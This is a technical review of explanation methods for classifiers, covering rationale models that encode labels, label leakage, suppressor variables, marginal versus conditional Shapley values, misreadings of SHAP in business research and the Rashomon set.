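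*The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* describes a model that makes the rationales within a class alike by the way it selects them. The model starts with an ordinary classifier trained on full texts. A selector keeps the first word of a text if this classifier predicts "positive" and the first two words if it predicts "negative". A predictor then learns to recover the classifier's prediction from those words. The resulting model is about as accurate as the ordinary classifier, but its rationales don't explain the classifier's predictions.

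A class-level word list would probably expose this version, because it would be full of words like "the" and "I". The paper also describes a less noticeable version, in which the selector keeps a text's three most positive words after a positive prediction and its three most negative words after a negative one. The word lists would then look sensible, and might even be correct about the data, since favourable reviews do contain more positive words. But the lists would be the same even if the first classifier had based its predictions on something else, such as the name of the brewery.

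People are also bad at working out what a selector is doing. The paper's experiments replaced single words in film reviews with close synonyms, without changing the predicted class. The rationale changed in 34% of cases for one model and 23% for another. For the first model, most of these changes affected words other than the replaced one. Graduate students who knew machine learning then tried to match rationales to the original and reworded sentences, and got 45 out of 80 right, which is close to chance.

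### Making the code unprofitable

Chang and colleagues designed class-wise adversarial rationalization to remove the advantage of such codes. Each class has its own game between three networks. For the class "liked the look", they are:

- a factual generator, which selects rationales from reviews that did like the look;
- a counterfactual generator, which selects rationales for the same class from reviews that did not like the look;
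- a discriminator, which receives a rationale and estimates the probability that it came from the factual generator.

Training rewards both generators when the discriminator's estimate is high. The counterfactual generator therefore learns to imitate the factual one, which in turn has to find rationales that are hard to imitate.

If the factual generator selects a comma from every review, the counterfactual generator can do the same, and the discriminator cannot tell their rationales apart. But suppose, as before, that "ruby" appears in 6% of the reviews that praise the look and 2% of the rest. The factual generator can put "ruby" in 6% of its rationales, but the counterfactual generator can put it in at most 2%. The factual generator therefore does best by selecting words that are much more common in its own class.

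Chang and colleagues prove that, in an idealised version of the game, the factual generator selects only words that are more common in its class than in the other, so the rationales would consist of class regularities. The proof assumes that:

- a text is a set of words, and the words occur independently of one another within each class;
- the generators decide about each word independently;
- the discriminator and the counterfactual generator play optimally;
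- there are only two classes, and the reward functions satisfy certain convexity conditions.

Real reviews violate the first assumption, since "red" and "amber" tend to occur together, and neural networks select words based on context. The idea still seems sound, because a network could also imitate a code based on keeping one word or two. But the proof doesn't cover such codes, and Chang and colleagues left a guarantee for more than two classes to future work. The game also doesn't correct for dataset artefacts. For example, "Henry" is more common in the space group, so a generator for that class would correctly select it.

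The table compares the method with the standard selector and predictor on beer reviews. Precision is the share of selected words that human annotators also marked. In the other test, people saw only the rationale and had to name both the aspect of the beer and the reviewer's opinion of it. They would get both right 17% of the time by guessing.

| Aspect | Precision, standard | Precision, adversarial | Named correctly, standard | Named correctly, adversarial |
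|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 72% | 76% | 54% | 59% |
| Aroma | 71% | 50% | 57% | 42% |
| Palate | 53% | 57% | 50% | 68% |

Chang and colleagues suggest that the method failed on aroma because reviewers often mix praise and criticism when describing it. A rationale for one class then covers only part of the marked passage, and the generator fills the rest of its quota with praise of other things.

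More generally, asking for evidence for a class that may have none can produce misleading rationales. In one beer review with a positive label for appearance, the rationale for the opposite class was "really light body like water", which the reviewer wrote about how the beer feels in the mouth. Pooling the rationales for "disliked the look" from all reviews might make wateriness appear to be a shared reason for disliking the look.

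### How selection creates a correlation

Selection can create a shared rationale without following a perfect code. Suppose a pattern T occurs in half of 500 positive texts and half of 500 negative texts, and the selector keeps T in 90% of the positive texts that contain it and 10% of the negative ones.

| | Positive | Negative | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| All texts | 500 | 500 | 0.5 |
| Texts that contain T | 250 | 250 | 0.5 |
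| Texts with T in the rationale | 225 | 25 | 0.9 |

So P(Y = 1 | T) = 0.5, but P(Y = 1 | T selected) = 225/250 = 0.9. In general,

odds of Y = 1 given T selected = (odds of Y = 1 given T) × (rate of keeping T in positive texts) / (rate of keeping T in negative texts)

which here is 1 × 0.9/0.1 = 9. Because T is unrelated to the class, the result depends entirely on the selector.

A selector that guessed the class from the other words with 90% accuracy, and kept T whenever it guessed "positive", would produce exactly these numbers. The presence of T in a text carries no information about the class, but its presence in the rationale carries 0.17 bits. That information comes from the other words in the text, which the selector used to decide whether to keep T.

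T would appear in 45% of positive rationales and 5% of negative ones, so it could easily top a ranked word list. As with the punctuation code, randomly reassigning the labels would not reveal the problem. For a single word, counting how often it occurs in the full texts of each class would reveal it. A pattern involving position or the number of words is harder to count because someone has to think of it first.

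In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) trace the problem to an approximation in earlier work, which treated the pairs of rationales and labels as a sample from P(Z, Y). The pairs actually come from P(Z, Y | g), where g is the particular selector used. T can therefore be independent of Y in the data and still depend on Y given g.

Training can then strengthen a small accidental difference. If the selector happens to keep T in 55% of positive texts and 45% of negative ones, the predictor can learn that T makes "positive" slightly more likely. This rewards the selector for keeping T in even more positive texts and fewer negative ones. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a trained model of the standard kind kept only a full stop from a review labelled positive for appearance. They call this example "cherry-picked", so it doesn't show how often this happens.

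### Random fragments

Liu and colleagues trained a selector using only the penalties on rationale length and shape, so it kept a random 10% of each beer review. A predictor trained on these fragments classified about 95% of the training reviews correctly for aroma, close to the accuracy of a predictor trained on full texts. The full-text predictor classified only about 58% correctly on the same fragments. Liu and colleagues conclude that the fragments contain very little sentiment and that the first predictor had learned to use trivial patterns in them.

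Most of this is probably plain overfitting. A selector that ignores the class keeps T equally often in positive and negative texts, so the calculation above gives 0.5. Any remaining association between fragments and labels is a coincidence in the training sample. A tenth of an average review is about 14 words, which is usually enough to identify the review, and a neural network could memorise the labels of the 30,338 training reviews. The 58% may also underestimate the sentiment in the fragments, because the full-text predictor was not trained on fragments.

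The predictor also did poorly on validation data, which is expected from overfitting but not from a code. A selector that encodes the class in punctuation can also do this for new texts, so the predictor would stay accurate. Good accuracy on held-out texts therefore can't rule out a code.

In a related experiment on ratings of appearance, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025, *Exploring Practical Gaps in Using Cross Entropy to Implement Maximum Mutual Information*) sampled new random fragments in every epoch (one pass through the training data), which makes memorising much harder. The resulting model did "not work at all". They attribute this to the small share of relevant words, since annotators marked only about 18% of the text, but the result is also consistent with the 95% having come from memorising.

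Overfitting still matters for shared rationales because the selector depends on the predictor for feedback. If the predictor can do well on the training data with almost any words, its feedback does little to push the selector toward better ones. In the same study, the selector's choices settled early. After about 100 epochs, only about two words per review changed from one training step to the next. On hotel reviews, the trained predictor was sometimes less accurate on the phrases that annotators had marked than on its own selector's choices. The words shared within a class may therefore depend partly on which words the selector happened to settle on early in training.

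Some of the shared words may barely affect the prediction. *Breaking Free from MMI* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) points out that a rationale that is 80% relevant and 20% noise can still be informative enough for a correct prediction. Replacing the noise would barely increase the mutual information, so training does little to encourage it. If the selector tends to fill the remaining space with the same sort of words, those words will also look like part of the shared rationale.

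### Attacking the predictor

In a second experiment in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu and colleagues tested ordinarily trained models by training an attacker, another selector that learns to pick words that make the predictor choose the wrong class. In the example with 1,000 texts, an attacker could keep T in 10% of the positive texts that contain it and 90% of the negative ones. Only 25 of the 250 rationales with T would then come from positive texts, although the predictor treats T as a sign of a positive text. The attacker can't do this with a phrase that never occurs in negative texts.

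The attacks on standard models succeeded very often for all three aspects of beer. This is better evidence than the results from random fragments, because these selectors were trained with the class labels in the usual way. It implies that the predictors respond to words found in texts of both classes. But these words need not be trivial, since a reviewer who dislikes a beer's look may praise its taste, and an attacker could select that praise. A successful attack therefore doesn't show whether the predictor responds to a punctuation code or confuses one aspect of the beer with another.

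Liu and colleagues also use the attacker as a remedy. During training, the predictor receives the attacker's selections as well as the selector's, and learns to give each class a probability of 1/2 on the attacker's. One might worry that this also teaches the predictor to ignore genuine evidence. Suppose a pattern occurs in a share p₁ of positive texts and p₂ of negative texts, the selector always keeps it in the positive ones, and the attacker always keeps it in the negative ones. The predictor's probability for "positive" then settles at

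(p₁ + p₂/2) / (p₁ + p₂)

This value is 1 for a phrase that occurs only in positive texts and 0.875 for "ruby". It is at least 0.75 for any pattern that is at least as common in positive texts as in negative ones, so Liu and colleagues conclude that genuine rationales survive.

But the same formula gives 0.75 for a full stop that occurs in every text. So in this idealised case, the remedy makes the code less rewarding than a genuine phrase but doesn't eliminate it. That difference may be enough to steer the selector away from the code.

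In the experiments, the success rate of the attacks fell to around 50%. Liu and colleagues also measured agreement with human annotators using the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of human-marked words that the selector finds. The score improved in all nine settings they tried on beer reviews, with the largest gain, from 48.8 to 57.8, for appearance. However, all the experiments on text used a single random seed. *Exploring Practical Gaps*, which has several of the same authors, compared the two methods over five seeds and found gains of only 0.3 to 4.6 points on six datasets, most of them smaller than the variation between seeds.

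A more direct remedy is to prevent the selector and predictor from developing a shared code. REAL-X, the method from *Have We Learned to Explain?*, trains its predictor separately on randomly masked inputs, so the predictor can't adapt to one selector's choices. This approach seems difficult to apply to text. In a later comparison on hospital records, REAL-X failed to train with any of five settings, and the experiment with new random fragments in every epoch had failed in a similar way.

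### Label leakage in ordinary attributions

Methods such as SHAP and Grad-CAM don't train a selector, but anyone who computes scores for one class and keeps only the highest is still selecting. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath prove three results about the effects of this selection in *Don't be fooled*.

A method that explains the true label can select features that predict that label better, on average, than the complete input does. The proof uses an input with two features. The first, x₁, is a random number between 0 and 1, and the second is always 0.5. The probability of class 1 is the average of the two. The method shows x₁ if it points towards the true label and otherwise shows the uninformative second feature.

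Suppose x₁ is 0.2, so the probability of class 1 is 0.35. If the label is class 0, the reader sees x₁ and correctly gives class 0 a probability of 0.65. If the label is class 1, the reader sees only the second feature and gives class 1 a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.35. In both cases, the true label looks at least as likely as it should. This is label leakage, because the method needs the label to choose which feature to hide.

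The second result is that this can't happen on average if the method selects features using only the input, because selecting part of an input can't add information about its class. Methods that explain the predicted class meet this condition because the prediction comes from the input. The third result is that these methods can still mislead about individual inputs by making the predicted class look more likely than the full input justifies.

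For example, a discharge summary may include the phrase "denies chest pain". Suppose the patient has a 55% probability of being readmitted soon. An explanation of the class "readmitted" gives "denies" a low score because the word counts against readmission. If the explanation leaves out "denies" and keeps "chest pain", the probability may appear to be 80%.

The effect on class-level rationales can be even larger. Suppose 100 patients were readmitted and 100 were not, and 40 summaries in each group contain "denies chest pain". The classifier treats "chest pain" as evidence for readmission and "denies" as evidence against it. Someone explains each patient's true label and keeps only the words that support it.

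| | Readmitted | Not readmitted |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries with "denies chest pain" | 40 | 40 |
| Rationales with "chest pain" | 40 | 0 |
| Rationales with "denies" | 0 | 40 |

The two classes now seem to have different characteristic words, although both sets of words come from a phrase that is equally common in each class. This can happen without a selector learning a code.

Jethani and colleagues tested explanation methods for leakage on three medical datasets: heart recordings, photographs of the retina and discharge summaries. They kept the highest-scoring features of each input, gave them to a separate model and measured the probability it assigned to the true label. They trained this model on randomly masked inputs, because a model retrained on each method's selections could learn to infer the class from the mask. In all three datasets, when the explanations used the true label, many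 of the seven class-dependent methods selected features from which the model predicted that label better than it did from the full input.

Errors in the separate model could also produce this result. To test this, Jethani and colleagues used methods that never receive the label and so can't leak it on average. These methods exceeded the full-input result in only two cases, and by a smaller margin, so leakage is probably the main reason for the larger excess.

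The methods in this check are distribution-aware, meaning that they look for features that preserve the probabilities of all the classes. SHAP-KL, one of two that Jethani and colleagues propose, gives a set of features S the value

v(S) = −D( p(Y | x) ‖ p(Y | x_S) )

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the probabilities based on S are from those based on the complete input x. In the hospital example, leaving out "denies" changes the probability from 55% to 80%, which gives a value of −0.16. A set that keeps the probability at 55% has a value of 0, so the method has a reason to include the word.

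The advantage of distribution-aware methods is much less clear when the other methods explain the predicted class instead of the true label. A distribution-aware method still scored best on the retinal photographs, but Grad-CAM did almost as well as the best of these methods on the heart recordings. On the discharge summaries, the best results came from a variant of SHAP and from LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's output around each input.

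Jethani and colleagues consider class-dependent methods legitimate when someone explains the same class for every input, for example to find which parts of molecules make them likely to stop bacteria from growing. Explaining the same class for every input also helps with class-level rationales. If one explains "readmitted" for all 200 patients, "chest pain" appears in 40 rationales in each group, and the apparent difference disappears.

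### Grouping by the predicted class

The way people group examples can also make their rationales more alike. Suppose a classifier checks reviews for three words. Each word occurs in half of all reviews, independently of the other two and of whether the reviewer liked the look. The classifier predicts "liked" if a review contains at least two of the words and "disliked" otherwise, so it is right half the time. Its rationale consists of the words that are present when it predicts "liked" and the words that are missing when it predicts "disliked". A word's presence and its absence count as different elements.

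| Examples grouped by | Mean Jaccard overlap within a class | Mean Jaccard overlap between classes |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted class | 0.63 | 0 |
| Actual class | 0.31 | 0.31 |

Each word occurs in 75% of the reviews that the classifier predicts as "liked" and 25% of the others, only because the classifier used the words to divide them. The shared rationale would pass the label-shuffling test if the labels were the classifier's predictions and fail it if they were the actual classes. It correctly describes what the classifier does, but it contains no information about which beers people like to look at.

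When examples are grouped by predicted class instead of true class, only the misclassified ones change groups, so the two groupings are more similar for an accurate classifier. The misclassified examples are often those that don't fit the pattern. A favourable review without the usual words moves out of the "liked" group, and an unfavourable review that contains them moves in, so the group looks more uniform than the real class. At about 80% accuracy, like that of the newsgroup classifiers, about one in five documents would change groups.

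*Automated Trustworthiness Oracle Generation* averages over only the correct predictions for a class. This excludes members of other classes, but it also excludes members of the class that the classifier failed to recognise. Anyone studying what the members of a class have in common should include those missed members, even though their rationales will probably make the class look less uniform.

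## From what the classifier uses to what the data contain

Premise 4, that what the classifier uses carries information about the class, can fail even when premises 1 to 3 hold. The watermark results in *Feature salience* give reason to doubt that heatmaps show exactly what the classifier used. This problem doesn't arise for a classifier simple enough to write down as a formula, but even that classifier may use features that aren't associated with the class and ignore features that are.

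### A useful feature that is unrelated to the class

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a good classifier uses age to judge whether a patient's reading is unusual. Age may then receive a high score, although age alone does not help predict the disease. Age is a suppressor here, a feature that is unrelated to the class but helps remove noise from a feature that is related to it.

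Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analyse a simple mathematical version with two features:

X₁ = S + D
X₂ = D

S is 1 for members of the class and −1 for everything else. D is zero-mean noise independent of S. Since X₁ − X₂ = S, a classifier that subtracts X₂ from X₁ is always right.

The most common form of SHAP scores each feature in a linear classifier by multiplying the feature's weight by the distance of its value from its average. Here X₁ scores S + D and X₂ scores −D. For a member of the class with D = 3, the scores are 4 and −3, which sum to the output, 1. The table shows the scores averaged over many inputs, assuming D follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2.

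| | X₁ | X₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy with this feature alone | 69% | 50% |
| Mean score in the class | 1 | 0 |
| Mean score outside the class | −1 | 0 |
| Mean absolute score, in either group | 1.79 | 1.60 |

The signed scores of X₂ cancel out because D is positive as often as negative in both groups, but their absolute values can't, so X₂ looks nearly as important as X₁. With more noise the two become almost indistinguishable. If the standard deviation is 10, the mean absolute scores are 8.02 and 7.98. Comparing the class with everything else doesn't help, because each feature has the same mean absolute score in both groups.

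For any linear classifier, the mean signed score of a feature within a class is

(weight of the feature) × (its mean in the class − its mean overall)

This is zero if the class has the same mean as the whole population, however large the weight. Signed averages are therefore much safer than absolute ones for describing a class, but they can depend on the baseline. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero would give age a large average score, because nobody's age is below zero. That average would be the same for patients with and without the disease, so one should compare the signed averages of the two groups. If a summary keeps only the features that support the class, positive and negative scores no longer cancel. X₂ has a positive score for half of the members, so it would appear in half of their rationales.

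### Should an important feature have to be associated with the class?

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues require that a method give importance to a feature only if the feature is statistically associated with the class. This requirement, which they call the statistical association property, would rule out suppressors by definition. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* had already defined importance this way in 2021, and found that many popular methods performed poorly when suppressors were present.

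Wilming and colleagues found that, in a slightly more general version of the example, gradients, Integrated Gradients, SHAP, counterfactual explanations and LIME all give X₂ some importance. One method that doesn't, called Pattern, computes the covariance between each feature and the classifier's output. In the example above, the output is S, which has a covariance of 1 with X₁ and 0 with X₂. Newer variants extend this idea to nonlinear classifiers.

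A common check on an explanation is to remove a supposedly important feature and see whether the classifier gets worse. A suppressor passes this check, since accuracy falls from 100% to 69% without X₂. The check only confirms that the feature is useful, which was already known.

It is less clear whether the classifier "uses" X₂ in the ordinary sense. Editing X₂ in the computer while leaving X₁ alone changes the output. If the noise D changes in the world, both features change together and the output stays the same. Haufe and colleagues apply this reasoning to a hiring model that gives weight to a protected attribute such as sex. The model may use the attribute as evidence about an applicant's performance, or to remove the attribute's influence on another measurement. An auditor who only has the scores can't tell which, and the two cases require very different responses.

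One can object that the requirement is too strict, because X₂ does carry information about the class once X₁ is known. Someone who knows only that X₁ is 2 can't be sure of the class, but can be after learning that X₂ is 1. Many features are informative only in combination, and this is normal in text.

In *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2023) studied a dataset of film reviews, at least 12% of which include a rating such as "3/10" that reveals the label. But "3" occurs in both favourable and unfavourable reviews, so by itself it has little association with the label. They clustered the rationales of 2,500 reviews that their classifier classified as negative. In one cluster, 98% of the reviews had such a rating, and this cluster contained half of the 245 reviews with one. They found no comparable group when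 they clustered the reviews by how strongly each word is associated with the predicted class. A rule that discarded every word without an association of its own could well have discarded "3".

The requirement makes more sense if it applies to the whole pattern the classifier uses. "3/10" is associated with unfavourable reviews, and "X₁ is greater than X₂" is associated with the class in the example. Likewise, "blood pressure is high for the patient's age" would be a real regularity of the disease. Listing "age" by itself is a mistake because readers will conclude that the disease is more common at some ages than at others. Ranked lists and average heatmaps encourage this mistake because they score features one at a time.

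Wilming and colleagues call their definition tentative and say future work needs to cover interactions between features. They also point out that real suppressors will rarely be perfectly unrelated to the class. If X₂ contained a trace of S, it would satisfy the requirement, but nobody has said how high its score should be.

### A feature that the classifier never reads

The opposite problem arises when the classifier ignores a feature that is associated with the class. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) give a simple example in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. X₁ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, X₂ always equals X₁, and the classifier outputs X₁ without using X₂.

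The credit that X₂ receives depends on a detail of SHAP that has not mattered so far. Because SHAP reveals features one at a time, it needs some assumption about the ones that are still hidden. There are two common choices:

- Conditional Shapley values assume that hidden features take values that go with the visible ones. If X₂ is 1, then X₁ must be 1 as well.
- Marginal Shapley values draw the hidden features from their overall distribution and ignore the visible ones. If X₂ is 1, X₁ is still equally likely to be 0 or 1.

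For an input where both features are 1, the calculation goes as follows.

| | Conditional | Marginal |
|---|---|---|
| Expected output with nothing revealed | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| With only X₁ revealed | 1 | 1 |
| With only X₂ revealed | 1 | 0.5 |
| With both revealed | 1 | 1 |
| Score of X₁ | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Score of X₂ | 0.25 | 0 |

In the conditional version, X₂ raises the expected output by 0.5 if it comes first and by nothing if it comes second, so its average contribution is 0.25. The two features share the credit equally, whereas in the marginal version X₁ gets all of it.

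Lundberg and Lee proposed the conditional version in their original paper on SHAP, but approximated it with the marginal one because that is easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation was itself the right method. The inputs to a program cause its output, however the corresponding things in the world are related. The way to find the effect of one input is therefore to set it by hand and leave the others as they are, which gives the marginal version. In their experiments with linear functions, marginal values also came closer to the correct contributions. This result was almost guaranteed, because they defined the correct contribution as the weight times the distance from the average, which is exactly the marginal Shapley value of a linear function.

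Their argument is convincing if the question is what this classifier does. For someone who wants to know about the class, giving X₂ no credit is a drawback, because X₂ is exactly as good a sign of the class as X₁. Marginal values also require the classifier's output for inputs that never occur, such as X₁ = 1 and X₂ = 0. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) illustrates this with two correlated features, where many of the required inputs lie far from any training data. The scores then depend partly on how the classifier extrapolates, which is a common source of classifier artefacts.

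Conditional values have their own problem, which the suppressor illustrates. Revealing X₂ first changes nothing, because the noise alone carries no information about S, but revealing it after X₁ turns an uncertain guess about S into certainty. X₂ gets half of that improvement, which is always in the direction of the correct class, so its scores no longer cancel out. With a standard deviation of 2, they average 0.40 in the class and −0.40 outside it.

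| | Associated with the class? | Mean marginal score in the class | Mean conditional score in the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressor | No | 0 | 0.40 |
| Copy that the classifier never reads | Yes | 0 | 0.25 |

Marginal values therefore give no credit to either feature on average, and conditional values give credit to both. Neither kind shows which feature is associated with the class.

### True to the model or true to the data

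*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known attempt to settle the dispute. It argues that marginal values are true to the model and conditional values are true to the data, so the choice between them depends on what one wants to know.

They use a bank that refuses loans as their example of wanting to know about the model. They trained a classifier on records of past loans to predict which applicants would default. They then ranked each applicant's features by score and set up to ten of the highest-ranked features to their average values. The predicted risk fell far more with the marginal ranking, unsurprisingly, because changing a feature that the model doesn't use can't change its prediction. Haufe and colleagues warn that advice based on such a ranking may lower the predicted risk without making the applicant any more likely to repay.

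They used measurements of 1,000 genes in patients with leukaemia. They simulated each patient's response to a drug by adding up the activity of 40 randomly chosen genes and some noise, so they knew which genes mattered. They trained a Lasso model, a type of linear model that tends to pick one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking the genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal values.

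They got similar results with marginal values by using an Elastic Net, which spreads weight over correlated features. Fitting it took seconds, while calculating the conditional values took six hours. The ranking of genes therefore depends on the type of model as well as the explanation method, even though both models learned from the same data.

Chen and colleagues also trained a model to predict deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. They left out body mass index, but the conditional values still gave it some importance because it is correlated with the other features. They suggest this could help auditors detect a model that relies on substitutes for a sensitive feature. But including body mass index in a list of what the model uses would be misleading.

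"True to the data" seems too strong a description of conditional values. They account for correlations among the features, but a feature can have a high conditional value without any association with the class, as the suppressor does. The gene experiment was not designed to reveal this, because its simulated response was a simple sum with no deliberate suppressors.

Later work has not ended the dispute. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third kind of Shapley value, which accounts for how the features affect one another in the world. Marginal values represent only direct effects, so they can miss a root cause that works through other features. However, causal values require causal knowledge that people studying an unfamiliar class may not have. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* describes undesirable effects of both standard kinds and also calls causal methods an interesting alternative.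 In June 2026, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* still called the choice "a source of controversy" and compared both standard kinds on four prediction tasks with US census data.

### What business researchers conclude from explanations

Many researchers draw conclusions about the data directly from explanations of a model. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) reviewed 181 business research papers that made substantial use of SHAP or LIME. They counted a paper as problematic if it treated an explanation as evidence about the real outcome instead of the model's prediction. For example, one paper used SHAP values to identify which smartphone features customers prefer, and another used them to find out what satisfies hotel guests.

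By this standard, 42.5% of the papers were problematic. The rate was 16.1% among the 56 papers in leading journals, which implies that it was more than half among the others. Wang and colleagues classified the papers by hand, compared their results with a language model's and re-examined the disagreements. They stopped collecting papers for the general part of the review once they had 150, so the percentages may not hold for the whole field.

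Wang and colleagues simulated 81 datasets from known formulas to find out how often such conclusions would be right. Each dataset had 5,000 examples and between 10 and 30 features. The datasets also differed in how strongly two of the features were correlated and in how many squared features and products of features the formula contained. For each dataset, they chose the best of many kinds of model, explained it with SHAP and LIME, and compared the explanations with the formula in two ways.

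Direction alignment is the share of cases in which a feature's score and the true outcome move in the same direction when only that feature's value is changed. Guessing would give about 0.5. Strength alignment is the rank correlation between the features' importance according to the explanation and their importance according to the formula. It is 1 if the two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. Both methods rank features by average absolute scores, which a suppressor can easily inflate.

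The explanations did well on average, with SHAP ahead of LIME, but they did much worse on some datasets. The lowest values were about 0.5 for SHAP's strength alignment and about 0.5 for LIME's direction alignment, which is no better than guessing. In a real study, the researcher has no formula to compare the explanations with, so they can't easily tell whether their dataset is one of the bad cases.

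#### Accuracy and correlation

More accurate models had better explanations. When Wang and colleagues compared models with accuracies between 70% and 90%, a five-percentage-point increase in accuracy was associated with a 0.104 increase in SHAP's direction alignment. They conclude that high accuracy is necessary, because a model that predicts badly hasn't learned the formula.

Accuracy is not sufficient, however, because equally accurate models can rely on different features. For each dataset, Wang and colleagues compared ten of the best models, whose accuracies were within three percentage points of one another. In one dataset, the same feature ranked first in importance out of 20 in one model and eleventh in another. Differences in rank were usually smaller, at around 10% of the number of features.

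Correlation between features was the main cause of poor alignment. Squares and products had less practical effect. This fits the example of the copied feature. The strongest correlation in the simulations was an exact copy, so 27 of the 81 datasets contained a copied feature.

An exact copy of a feature makes the test somewhat unfair. Suppose a formula gives a feature a weight of 0.8 and its copy a weight of −0.3. Weights of 0.5 and 0 would produce the same data, although the copy matters in the first formula and not in the second. Nobody could recover the true ranking from the data, with or without a model. The simulations measure whether explanations recover the formula behind the data, which is more than a class regularity requires, because a copy with a weight of zero is still associated with the outcome.

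#### Agreement as a warning sign

Wang and colleagues propose a practical check that doesn't require the formula. The check is to train several models with about the same accuracy, rank the features for each model and average the rank correlation over pairs of models. In the simulated datasets, they tested whether this agreement predicts alignment, and whether alignment can also be predicted from how often the models make the same predictions. The table shows the correlation of each measure with alignment.

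| | Direction alignment | Strength alignment |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, agreement between explanations | 0.33 | 0.79 |
| SHAP, agreement between predictions | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| LIME, agreement between explanations | 0.22 | 0.70 |
| LIME, agreement between predictions | 0.13 | 0.02 |

Agreement between explanations is a good guide to whether the ranking of features is right, but a weak guide to direction. For SHAP, it is no better a guide to direction than agreement between predictions. It is unclear whether averaging the explanations of several models helps. Wang and colleagues write in their main text that averaging improved SHAP's direction alignment, but in an appendix they write that averaging made the alignment significantly worse.

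Low agreement is a useful warning, but high agreement may be less reassuring than it appears. In the suppressor example, every linear classifier that is always right subtracts X₂ from X₁. These classifiers all give X₂ the same share of the absolute scores, so they agree perfectly about a feature that has no association with the class. Haufe and colleagues also warn that explanations may consistently highlight a suppressor because it is consistently useful, and that people may take this as proof that it distinguishes the classes.

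Wang and colleagues recommend using explanations to propose hypotheses and other methods to test them. They cite a study in which Zhang and Luo used SHAP to find features that might affect restaurant survival, then estimated the effects with a causal inference method.

### When a model can be evidence about the world

In *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) are more optimistic. They agree that researchers often confuse the model with the world, but argue that researchers can still use a good model to answer some questions about the world if they pose those questions in the right way.

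Their argument begins with the best possible predictor. If training rewards accurate probabilities, this predictor outputs P(Y | X), the true probability of each class given the input, which is a property of the data distribution. A model that comes close to the best predictor therefore contains approximate information about that distribution, even if none of its individual parameters means anything. The researcher must then find a calculation that would give the right answer if the model were perfect.

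Suppose the question is how the class depends on a single feature Xⱼ. If m is the best predictor, then

P(Y = 1 | Xⱼ) = average of m(X) over all inputs with that value of Xⱼ

In the suppressor example, averaging the classifier's outputs over inputs with the same value of X₂ gives 0 for every value of X₂, since half of these inputs belong to the class and half do not. This correctly shows no association. For the copied feature, the average output is 1 when X₂ is 1 and 0 when X₂ is 0, which correctly shows a perfect association even though the classifier does not use X₂. The average is correct in both cases where the Shapley values were not.

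It also makes the choice between equally accurate models less troubling. A classifier that reads only X₁ and one that reads only the copy of X₁ have opposite marginal Shapley values. But the two classifiers give the same output for every input that occurs, so the average is the same for both.

Freiesleben and colleagues demonstrate the method on data about pupils in Portuguese schools, using it to study how grades in mathematics are related to grades in Portuguese. A neural network that used all the available information about the pupils had a mean squared error of 8.9, compared with 16.0 for a linear model that used only the Portuguese grade. They averaged the network's predictions over pupils with similar Portuguese grades. The predicted mathematics grade rose clearly for Portuguese grades between 8 and 17, on a scale from 0 to 20. Few pupils had grades outside that range, so the uncertainty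 there was too large to say much.

Their approach has several conditions:

- The question must be about an association, and the best possible predictor must be able to answer it, perhaps with some knowledge of how the features are distributed.
- The model must be close to that best predictor.
- The calculation must use realistic inputs. This rules out methods that shuffle one feature without regard to the others.
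- Researchers must estimate the uncertainty that comes from the model as well as from the limited data.
- They must not draw causal conclusions without further assumptions or experiments.

The condition about the model depends on how much better a model could have been, which is usually unknown, rather than on accuracy alone. Some classes are hard to predict from the available features, and then even the best predictor makes many mistakes. In Wang and colleagues' simulated dataset about people downloading an app, for example, their model was right only 72% of the time, largely because of noise that they had added themselves.

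Estimating the uncertainty is also difficult. For the school grades, most of it came from the model rather than the averaging. Confidence intervals that include the model's contribution assume that the training procedure would give the right answer on average over many training sets, which Freiesleben and colleagues admit nobody can test.

They recommend conditional Shapley values for measuring how much each feature contributes to predicting the outcome for a particular input. X₂ does contribute in the suppressor example, so its score of 0.40 is reasonable. But it would be a mistake to take that score as evidence that X₂ is associated with the class.

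With enough labelled examples, one could skip the model and average the labels for each value of a feature, so the model's errors would not matter. Freiesleben and colleagues advise against using a model when there is a more reliable way to compute the answer. They see models as mainly useful when inputs are plentiful but labels are expensive or won't be known until later. A model can then fill some of the gaps between labelled examples, as long as the new inputs resemble the old ones.

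Most of the business studies used tables with a limited number of named features, for which such an analysis is at least possible. The analysis is harder for images. Knowing how the probability of "horse" depends on the brightness of one pixel is of little use, and asking about manes or watermarks requires some way to translate these concepts into pixels. Freiesleben and colleagues leave this problem open. The segmentation that Hinns and Martens use provides only a partial translation.

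## Whether equally accurate classifiers give the same class-level rationales

Premise 5 is that a shared rationale does not depend on which accurate classifier someone trained. This can fail when a feature is copied, as in the previous section, because two equally accurate classifiers may each use a different copy and have no feature in common.

### The Rashomon set

Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four witnesses describe the same encounter in different ways. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define it precisely. They start with a family F of possible models, such as all linear classifiers, and a reference model f₀ that predicts well. The Rashomon set is

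R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f₀) + ε }

where L(f) is the expected loss of f, for example its error rate, and ε is the extra loss one is willing to tolerate. In practice, researchers estimate the loss from a sample.

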